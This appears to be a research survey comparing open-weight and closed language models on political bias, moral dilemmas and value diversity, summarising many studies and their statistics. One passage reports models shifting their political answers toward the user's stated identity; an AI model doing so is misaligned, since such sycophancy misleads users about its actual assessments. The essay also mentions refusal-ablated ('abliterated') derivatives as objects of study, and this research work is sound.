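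Khetan and Khetan had the judges score a deliberately balanced reply, and it averaged 15.5, so zero isn't the neutral point on this scale. Measured from 15.5, Grok is 23 points to the right, and the other models are between 9 and 23 points to the left. Grok wouldn't clearly be on the right if zero were neutral, because its mean of −7.8 is too close to zero given how much its scores varied.

Some of the gap between Grok's score and those of the other models comes from how certain Grok sounds. The scoring counts moral certainty as a conservative trait, and Grok showed far more of it than any other model. This trait alone moves Grok's score 7.9 points to the right. Arguing for socialism with complete confidence would also move a model's score to the right on this trait.

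The models' positions on particular issues didn't always match their scores. Grok and Claude both opposed a $25 minimum wage, and Grok and DeepSeek both opposed a carbon tax. All eight models supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk.

The closed models' means span 4.3 points without Grok and 36.9 points with it, while the open-weight models' means span 12.9. One company's decision about how its assistant should behave therefore changes which group is more diverse.

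*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used the 2026 Swedish election as a test and had six models write about 107 political proposals. The models produced more than 148,000 texts across 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Most of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and none clearly favored one party. Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender.

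Scores for each proposal run from −2 (against) to 2 (for). Grok's scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other models, compared with 0.82 for both Claude and Gemini. Claude's and Gemini's profiles were close to those of DeepSeek and Mistral, so the models didn't divide by openness here either. GPT ranked the proposals much as the others did but wrote more neutral texts, so its scores differed from the other models' scores by more, on average, than Grok's did.

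Grok stood out from the other five models by taking the conservative side on two proposals about gender. It scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged 0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, it scored 1.92 and the others averaged 0.79. The others tended to support both proposals, although the proposals have opposing political aims, so their scores may partly reflect a tendency to write in favor of whatever the prompt proposed.

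### Grok and GPT on American candidates

The starkest contrast between two closed models comes from the American midterm elections. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races, three times per race, with web search turned on. The prompt told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts:

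| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Of these, Democrats | 97.4% | 8.3% |
| Of these, Republicans | 2.6% | 91.7% |

Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10% of midterm races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). A district's partisan lean made only a limited difference to their picks. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

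These choices also depended on what the models found online. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in those for 23%. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT in 43. Convovo changed both the search setting and the question, so it isn't clear which caused the refusals. The 92% figure therefore describes Grok with a search engine and a forceful prompt. 林 also reports that the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question.

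Grok's position has varied between tests. Rozado found Grok-3 closer to the centre than other leading models on four political tests. In Sakhawat and colleagues' study, Grok 4 was slightly right of centre on economics in two of the three quizzes, but had the second-highest score of all 26 models for cultural progressivism. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models included in free writing, which they put first and which they developed most. It found all eight to be left-libertarian. Grok 4 was closest to the baseline on economics, and opened with a left-wing argument 52% of the time, compared with 59% to 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

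Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. That supports the idea that the change was deliberate, as does Musk's stated wish, reported by Chalmers University of Technology, for the model to be more in line with his own views. But the studies above used different versions of Grok and different tests, so comparing their results can't show whether Grok moved steadily to the right.

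### Slant as readers judge it

Most of these studies use a scoring formula or another model to decide what counts as left-wing, but one large American survey asked people. Researchers collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and showed them, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who rated the answers' slant 180,126 times. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans both thought nearly all the models favored Democratic views. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

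People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral, and both companies' assistants are closed. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that xAI's models were second to OpenAI's in perceived left slant. American readers in early 2025 therefore did not yet see Grok as the conservative exception. Asking the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans, so some of the perceived slant came from how the answers were presented.

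*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported a Washington Post test, published in June 2026, that limited answers to 30 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80% of its answers, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, also leaned left more often than right.

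The 30-word limit may have made the answers more one-sided. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* argues that short, forced answers bring out a model's underlying tendencies, while users in longer conversations mostly see how well it compensates for them. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini could therefore partly reflect how each model uses the limited space. But Gemini usually presented two sides within the same limit.

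The companies' own tests measure balance rather than position. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). But in Sakhawat and colleagues' study, GPT-5 was 2.6 points further left on economics than GPT-4o. These results can both be true if GPT-5 is better at presenting several views but picks a more left-wing answer when it has to choose.

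In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, described in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, and Grok 4 scored 96% despite its unusual stances. Two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and the open-weight Llama 4 scored 66%.

### What models will argue on request

A model's default position may also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, the models' answers moved right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, about eight times as far as they moved in the other direction. The models that started further left tended to move further. Their shared lean appears whenever the user gives no political identity, but the models readily depart from it.

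Azzopardi and Moshfeghi had 27 models write essays in extreme political roles. The share of the Political Compass that each model's essays covered ranged from 0.3% for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and seven models covered more than half. Most of the 27 were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions or for a combination of free markets and social liberty. The essays extended further into the left-libertarian corner, where most of the models already were.

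Averages calculated from the published table favour the closed models:

| | 13 open-weight models | 14 closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of the compass | 24.0% | 35.3% |
| Median | 21.4% | 37.4% |
| Lowest | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Highest | 53.5% | 67.5% |

The difference of 11 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 28, so it could easily be due to chance. Most of the models are also old, and age seems to matter more than openness. Llama 2 covered 1.7%, Llama 3 14.8% and Llama 4 50.6%, while coverage by OpenAI's models rose from 23.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 62.5% for GPT-5 mini. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi ran the open-weight models on their own computers, which favours small versions that may play the roles badly.

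Models with similar default positions can have very different ranges. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o all had defaults within a point of the economic centre, and each covered between 45% and 57% of the compass. DeepSeek-R1's default was only slightly further left, but it covered 1.3% of the compass.

Some of the default positions are doubtful, however. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both default to 0.4 on the economic axis and 2.4 on the social axis, which the table labels authoritarian. The scoring formula that Gurgurov and colleagues describe starts at 0.38 and 2.41 before any answers count. The two models probably wrote neutral essays or refused, and the formula scored their lack of a position as mildly authoritarian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can take sides, since it covered 51.4% of the compass when given roles.

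*Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) tested the same ability on a more everyday task, summarising news articles with a given political slant. Grok 4 did best, especially on right-leaning summaries, which all the open-weight models struggled to write. A closed assistant might therefore write a better conservative text than an open-weight model, even when both lean left by default. Testing a source model and its abliterated version with Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's eight roles would show whether removing refusals improves this ability.

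## Moral dilemma surveys across open-weight and closed models

Whether a model is open-weight or closed reveals little about its politics, but an early survey found differences between the two groups on moral dilemmas. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) tested 28 models, 12 open-weight and 16 closed, on scenarios with two possible actions. The right action was clear in 687 scenarios, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and neither action was clearly better in another 680. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were undecided in the ambiguous ones. But several closed models had firm preferences in the ambiguous cases too, and four of them mostly agreed with each other. All 28 models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the scenarios and the method.

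### From varied wordings to a probability

In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The child can refuse or help. Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario to the models in six forms, made from three styles of question with the two actions in either order. They collected ten replies per form in the ambiguous cases and used a set of rules to match each reply to one of the actions. If $p_z$ is the share of replies to form $z$ that choose to refuse, the model's overall probability of refusing is

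$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6} p_z$$

and its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\bar{p}\log_2\bar{p} - (1-\bar{p})\log_2(1-\bar{p})$$

which is 0 if the model always chooses the same action and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

Suppose a model refuses to help the mother die in 10, 10, 9, 8, 6 and 5 of its ten replies to the six forms. Its overall probability of refusing is 48/60, or 0.8, and its entropy is 0.722. The average of the six forms' separate entropies, 0.527, is the uncertainty that remains when the wording is fixed. The other 0.195 comes from differences between the wordings and equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the six sets of answers. Scherrer and colleagues subtract this divergence from 1 to get a consistency score, here 0.805.

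Separating the two parts matters because very different models can have the same average. A model that always picks the first action listed and one that answers at random both lack a moral preference, and both have a probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 1. However, the first model is certain within each wording and has a consistency of 0, while the random model is completely uncertain and has a consistency of 1.

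Refusals can also look like indecision. Scherrer and colleagues instructed models that tended to refuse not to reply that a language model can't answer moral questions, and they excluded any invalid answers that remained. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a scenario, they set its probability for that form to 0.5.

### Why the closed models agreed

Scherrer and colleagues compared the preferences of the models that were reasonably consistent and certain by correlating their probabilities across the ambiguous scenarios. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 correlated at 0.75 or more in every pairing. For example, all four refused to help the mother die and chose to continue a revolution that would lead to deaths but could free many people. None of them correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group, which contained all the open-weight models in the comparison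 and two closed models from AI21 Labs.

Scherrer and colleagues suggested that the four closed models agreed because their developers had trained them on human preferences, although Google hadn't disclosed whether it did so for PaLM 2. The open-weight models in the second group had been tuned only on collections of academic tasks. The closed models may also have agreed because they were more capable, since they were probably much larger than the open-weight ones, which had at most about 7 billion parameters. It is less likely that they agreed because they answered more consistently, since the comparison already left out the most erratic models.

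If preference training caused the agreement, the divide should have narrowed, because most open-weight assistants now go through that training too. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 open-weight and closed models. Nineteen usually preferred the action that followed the moral rule at stake, such as "do not kill". Newer models from Meta and DeepSeek tended to follow the rules more firmly than older ones, as did newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits the training explanation, but newer models are also more capable, which could account for the change instead. Two models can also follow the rules equally often but make different exceptions, so similar rates don't show that they agree on individual scenarios.

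Sauter and Schirmer then added details that gave a reason to break the rule, such as making the person in danger a relative. Nearly all the models became more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Newer open-weight models respond more strongly to these details than older ones, but newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic respond less strongly, so the two groups may be diverging in this respect.

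Model size seems to explain much of the difference between open-weight and closed models in another large survey. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone. They calculated how strongly nine features, such as age, affected whom each model spared. On each feature, a score of 1 or −1 means the model always favours one side, and 0 means no preference. The median distance between a model's nine scores and those of human respondents was 0.9 for closed models and 1.2 for open-weight models. It was also 0.9 for open-weight models with more than 10 billion parameters.

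A model that chose at random would score 0 on every feature and be about 1.1 or 1.2 from the human scores. The typical open-weight model was therefore no closer to people than random choice would be. Many small models may have had hardly any moral preferences to measure. But random choice can't explain the largest distances. The 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 were 2.0 away, partly because they tended to save the smaller group.

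Smaller models also tend to react more to morally irrelevant text, according to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). In clear-cut scenarios, negative but irrelevant text changed the probability of choosing the moral action by an average of 1.5 percentage points in Qwen3 32B and 16.8 in Qwen3 0.6B. The trend did not hold for Gemma, where the smallest model changed less than the largest.

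Closed models whose preferences are equally far from people's can still disagree with one another. In Ahmad and Takemoto's results, Claude 3 Opus favoured a car's passengers over pedestrians (a score of −0.4), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians (0.5). Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the same feature went from −0.7 to 0.7 between two releases. The agreement that Scherrer and colleagues found evidently didn't extend to every kind of dilemma.

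More recent closed models do seem to agree closely on everyday moral judgments. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 short cases and, for three of the five types of case, choose reasons from a list. The closed models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The open-weight ones were four models from the Gemma family. The three closed models gave the same verdict 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for the human annotators. They also agreed more often on the reasons, where 1 means complete agreement:

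| Type of reason | People | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral principles, everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 |
| Moral principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 |

In one case, a driver refuses to pay a toll in cash because the car is stolen. All three people and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

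The closed models came from three competing companies, yet they agreed with each other more than the four Gemma models did, despite the Gemma models' common ancestry. This could again reflect ability, because the Gemma models had only 12 or 27 billion parameters. The evidence so far can't separate the effects of ability and preference training, since the most capable models have usually had the most preference training. A fair test would vary model size while keeping preference training the same, and vice versa.

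Models trained towards different norms should make different moral judgments. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 472 scenarios in Chinese. ChatGPT and Gemini leaned towards individualistic principles, while Baidu's closed Ernie and the open-weight ChatGLM leaned towards collectivist ones, so the models divided by country rather than by openness. But when the researchers reworded a question about whether something was moral, the Chinese models were less consistent, at 53% for Ernie and 58% for ChatGLM, compared with 68% for Gemini and 84% for ChatGPT. Some of the apparent cultural difference could therefore be noise.

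### Do the models share a ranking of values?

Models might disagree about particular dilemmas but still put the same values first. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, such as whether to move to a city for a more fulfilling life or stay in a stable small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values into four categories. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 then chose between the options. All three chose exploration and growth most often when it conflicted with another value, though its lead over achievement wasn't statistically significant. Benevolence and connection came last for all three.

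This is some evidence of convergence between open-weight and closed models, but only from three models, one of which also labelled the values. The researchers didn't compare the models' choices with people's, so the results don't show whether the models are more alike than people would be. Two models can have the same overall ranking and still choose differently in many individual dilemmas.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that averaging can create a ranking that the models don't follow. It tested five models on conflicts between moral principles at several levels of severity. After averaging over severity and the order of the options, four of the five seemed to have coherent, similar rankings, but none of the four rankings matched the same model's choices before averaging.

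For example, suppose one model chooses care over fairness in 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones, while a second model does so in 30% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones. If half the cases are mild and half are severe, both models choose care 60% of the time and appear to share a preference for it, even though they disagree in most cases.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' choices were consistent enough to reflect stable preferences. In October 2024, 39 models rated five statements from 0 to 5, including one about whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In 160 further rounds, they could choose only from a list of 100 sets of ratings, with trade-offs that changed from round to round. If a model's choices show that it prefers set A to set B, directly or through a chain of other choices, it shouldn't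 later choose B when A is clearly within reach. Economists use this test to check whether someone's purchases could follow from stable preferences.

Seror compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 simulated sets of random choices. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95% of the simulations. Three were closed (versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and four were open-weight (Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 1.5 110B and Mixtral 8×22B). If all 39 had answered at random, about two would be expected to pass this test, and the chance of seven or more passing would be about 0.3%. Some of the seven therefore probably had real preferences, but one or two could have passed by chance.

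To compare the seven models, Seror repeatedly combined random samples of their choices and sorted the models into groups whose joint choices were consistent enough to fit one set of preferences. Pairs of models fell into the same group between 24% and 48% of the time, averaging about 30%. The two Llama models were the least like the others. Seror concluded that the models share a core of moral reasoning, but this claim is stronger than the evidence, because two models can make quite different choices and still fit one set of preferences. Seror also estimated that most of the models' ideal ratings were close to the middle of the scale, but random choices would produce roughly the same result.

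### Values that no model puts first

Comparing models with people can show which moral positions the models are missing. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave ten dilemmas to 1,649 American adults and 23 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek families. Each dilemma set two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user who has had a bad day wants a resignation letter at once. Writing it favours autonomy, while talking through savings and alternatives first favours helpfulness.

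The researchers asked the models each dilemma in 21 wordings and both orders, and counted only answers that stayed the same when the order changed. None of the 23 models chose autonomy or helpfulness most often, although 19% of the people put autonomy first and 18% put helpfulness first. If the models' top values varied as people's do, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 46,000 if all 23 models were independent. Models from the same family aren't independent, and using one draw for each of the six families raises the chance to about 6%, so the gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

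Mitic and colleagues also report that the models cover only about 2% of the range of human profiles. This figure overstates how alike the models are because it is a four-dimensional volume. The models' range is about 39% as wide as people's in each dimension, and $0.39^4$ is about 0.02. The human group is also far larger, which widens its range, so a fairer comparison would use random groups of 23 people.

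Newer models seem to be converging. In dilemmas where little was at stake, the share of choices in favour of autonomy changed as follows:

| Family | Oldest model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 67% | 3% |
| Llama | 14% | 0% |
| Gemini | 29% | 0% |
| GPT | 23% | 0% |
| Claude | 33% | 28% |
| Grok | 31% | 33% |

Each percentage comes from only 27 to 42 choices, but the fall in four families is large. Two of these families, DeepSeek and Llama, are developers' own open-weight models, so the trend isn't limited to closed models. Grok is again an exception. When the stakes were high, its oldest model never chose autonomy and its newest chose it 41% of the time.

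Model families still differ on other trade-offs. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios and found that families differed systematically in which values they prioritized.

### Clinical decisions as a counterexample

The clearest evidence against convergence comes from medicine. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin et al., 2026) compared 12 leading models with 25 American physicians on 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one case, the options are to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or release them. Holding the patient serves beneficence (the patient's interests) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), but goes against autonomy and justice.

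The researchers estimated how much weight each doctor and model gave to these four values. If $p_i$ is the probability of choosing the first option in case $i$, then

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

where $\Delta_{i,v}$ is how much better the first option serves value $v$ than the second does, and $w_v$ is the weight of that value. They then converted the weights into shares that add up to 1.

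The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs was 0.0998 for the models and 0.1135 for the physicians. The difference of −0.014 has a 95% interval from −0.064 to 0.040, so there is no evidence that the models were less diverse. But the interval is wide, and the models could be anywhere from about half as diverse as the physicians to a third more diverse.

Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' combined profile than most individual physicians were. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Perplexity's Sonar Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% in the physicians' profile. This fits the low priority on autonomy that Mitic and colleagues found, though not all the medical models shared it.

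The two studies can disagree about diversity partly because they compared models with different human groups. Physicians share a training and a professional code, so they may vary less than the general public, which would make their diversity easier for models to match. The estimates also depend on which values the researchers assigned to each option. When other physicians reassigned the values, the most heavily weighted value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed much less.

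A user who consults only one model doesn't see the range of views found across models. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times they were asked in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians.

### What the surveys can say about derivatives

No large dilemma survey appears to include an abliterated model or one its maker describes as uncensored, though a few other derivatives do appear. Sauter and Schirmer tested OpenHermes 2.5, the community fine-tune that almost never refused Rozado's political questions. In the original scenarios, its choices matched those of 132 human respondents in 7 of 20 cases, compared with 13 for GPT-4o mini. But when the researchers added consequences or emotional detail, the changes in its answers resembled the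 changes in people's more closely than GPT-4o mini's did. Like Rozado, Sauter and Schirmer didn't test OpenHermes's Mistral base model.

Two of the four open-weight models in Machidon and colleagues' study are Slovenian derivatives of Gemma. The larger one's verdicts matched those of most annotators in 80% of cases, compared with 86% for Google's Gemma of the same size. The gap was 15 percentage points on duties and excuses. This suggests that adapting a model to another language can shift its moral verdicts. But the study doesn't compare each derivative with its exact source model, and the smaller derivative did slightly better overall than the smaller Gemma.

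Ahmad and Takemoto tested two sizes of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and the smaller one showed almost no preference between young and old or between people and pets. Survey results from a hub full of small derivatives could likewise look like unusual moral views when many of the models are choosing almost at random.

The surveys give some reason to expect derivatives to inherit moral judgments as well as a political lean. If preference training causes the agreement among assistants, that agreement should carry over to models made from them. Refusal ablation also left moral verdicts about the same in two of the three models that Reblitz-Richardson tested.

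Scherrer and colleagues' 680 ambiguous scenarios would make a good test of abliteration. If the edit changed 15% of a model's choices, researchers could reliably detect a net shift of about 4 percentage points with these scenarios, compared with about 15 points with Reblitz-Richardson's 48. The consistency score would help them distinguish a new preference from damage to the model. They would have to score refusals separately, though, because assigning unanswered scenarios a probability of 0.5 creates the same false shifts as midpoint scoring on political tests.

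Testing derivatives on Mitic and colleagues' dilemmas would show whether they widen the range of values that models express. In the resignation example, the option that favours autonomy is to do what the user asks, which uncensored models are built to do. Some of them might therefore put autonomy first, which about a fifth of the people but none of the 23 models did. To distinguish a moral priority from obedience, the test would also need dilemmas in which respecting one person's autonomy means refusing another's request.

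## Value questionnaires and the sameness of models

The dilemmas of Mitic and colleagues revealed two human priorities that no model shared. Broader value questionnaires can show how much of the range of human values models fail to cover, and whether open-weight models cover more of it than closed ones. The answer depends partly on which people the models are compared with, since on clinical cases leading models varied about as much as physicians did.

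### People and models on one map

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest comparison, between 106 models (83 open-weight and 23 closed) and about 95,000 people who had taken the World Values Survey. Each model answered 242 of the survey's questions in 625 imagined situations, which varied in economic pressure, social norms and other factors. The researchers used the answers to score both people and models on ten values, including power, tradition, benevolence and self-direction. They then fitted a two-dimensional map to the human profiles, so that people with similar values lay close together, and placed the models on it.

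People filled a broad, connected area, which the researchers divided into five types. The models gathered at its edge. Closed models formed the tightest clusters, just outside the human area, while open-weight models were more scattered and partly overlapped with it. None of the 22 models the paper lists individually was closest to the most common human type, which covers 37% of people. Ten were closest to the rarest type, which covers about 10% and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

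The researchers conclude that models share a narrow core of values, but their own figures show larger differences than the map does. These are the results for the 22 listed models:

| | 12 models listed as closed | 10 models listed as open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the average person | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Shortest distance | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Longest distance | 1.51 | 1.15 |
| Mean dispersion of a model's own answers | 0.19 | 0.11 |

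If one model is 1.51 from the average person and another is 0.54, the two must be at least 0.97 apart. That is nearly twice the average distance between people that the paper reports, 0.527. The same reasoning puts two of the open-weight models at least 0.74 apart. Both groups therefore contain models that differ more than typical people do. The map can hide these differences because it was built around human profiles, and such a map may place models close together even when they are very different from each other.

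Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that the scatter of the open-weight models isn't real diversity, and that these models are too limited to form one stable set of values. However, the last row of the table shows that the open-weight models' answers varied less than the closed models'. Each model answered about 150,000 times, so chance errors should mostly cancel out. The scatter must come mainly from consistent tendencies.

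But a consistent tendency isn't necessarily a value, since a model that favours the second option whatever the question will also have a stable position on the map. Six of the ten open-weight models were closest to a human type with low scores on all ten values, which is roughly the position a model might have if its answers depended little on the questions.

The comparison also reflects model size more than openness. All ten models listed as open-weight have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The paper lists DeepSeek's chat model and Kimi K2 as closed, although both are large open-weight models. Their distances from the average person were 0.92 and 0.95, close to GPT-5's 0.97, and all three were nearest to the same human type.

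### Everyday requests in five countries

People may also differ in the values they want an assistant's answers to reflect. To measure this, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). Each participant saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 ordinary requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers to each.

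For most prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. For example, someone who says they are struggling with a loss might get an answer about finding support in their faith or one about giving themselves time to heal. The second runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy.

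Participants within every country differed widely. Most were near the middle, but each of the four combinations of values had many people who clearly preferred it. Twenty-one open-weight and commercial models then wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o classified the answers by the values they favoured. In English, all 21 models almost always gave secular and self-expressive answers. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

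According to the paper, the models' English answers match the preferences of only 41% of people. This counts everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions, so it includes people who are more secular or self-expressive than any of the models. If the prompts were evenly divided, each person's score rests on only about seven choices per dimension, so some of the variation between people is chance. But chance can't explain why all 21 models were on the same side of the middle.

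Most of the models could probably have written the missing answers. On average, 15% of sets of four ordinary answers from a model included a traditional answer, and 30% included one favouring survival values. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. A single model asked for diverse answers can offer more variety than a large collection of models answering by default. Four answers written this way by one model were more useful for teaching a model varied preferences than ordinary answers from 21 models.

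### Can survey answers teach a model variety?

One possible remedy is to train models on the survey answers of people from many cultures, but this can make the models' answers less varied. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) fine-tuned six small open-weight models on answers from the World Values Survey. The models had to answer as particular people, with a given country, age, education and so on. The paper measured diversity by how much the answers differed between people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9 on this measure.

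The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and all scored below 11 afterwards, although their answers then more closely matched those of the people they were imitating. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of real respondents said "somewhat". Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time, which is close to the other common answers. The models had learned a typical answer even though their training data contained individuals' varied answers, not averages.

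*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found a similar loss of variety in larger models, and most of the loss was present before any training on surveys. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers to the same question in the same country. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as those of the people it imitates.

| Llama 3.1 70B and its Tulu 3 descendants | Ratio |
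|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 |
| After preference optimization | 0.64 |
| Final version | 0.60 |
| Preference-optimized version, trained further on survey answers | 0.50 |

The first stage of post-training removed about half the spread and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Some of the base model's spread was probably error, because its answers were on average further from people's real answers than those of Meta's instruction-tuned version. But the spread wasn't all error, because the base model's overall distribution of answers was closer to people's than any other model's.

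The closed and open-weight models had similar average ratios, about 0.68 for both groups. Four closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranged from 0.58 to 0.87, and four open-weight assistants, including the final Tulu model, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. These results describe how well the models imitate different people, not how far apart the models' own default positions are.

Training on human answers doesn't have to reduce variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

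$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. If people split 60% to 40% on a question, $C$ is 0.52. A model that gives the majority answer 90% of the time has a $C$ of 0.82, about 1.6 times as high. Three of the four small open-weight models they tested began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough training data, all four came close to 1 on each of three surveys.

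They also prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of people's answers, $q$ is the model's, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Supervised fine-tuning tries to make this divergence as small as possible. If it succeeds, the model's answers must become about as varied as people's.

The amount of data and the training method may explain why the studies disagree. Zhang, Xu and Zhang used answers from only 20 people per country and trained on them once. In Ziaei's experiments, supervised fine-tuning on survey answers lowered a smaller model's ratio by only 0.05, while preference optimization lowered it by 0.11. Ziaei also mostly recorded each model's single most likely answer, which hides any variety in the rest of its distribution. But sampling more randomly barely helped in the two models where Ziaei tried it, so the recording method isn't the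 whole explanation.

### When different models write the same thing

Studies of general writing are less direct evidence, but they cover many more models, including some community-made ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, and compared pairs of answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

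The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs. It was 0.81 for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and the closed GPT-4o, whose descriptions of iPhone cases shared whole phrases. Jiang and colleagues also reported that the models' metaphors about time formed two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers.

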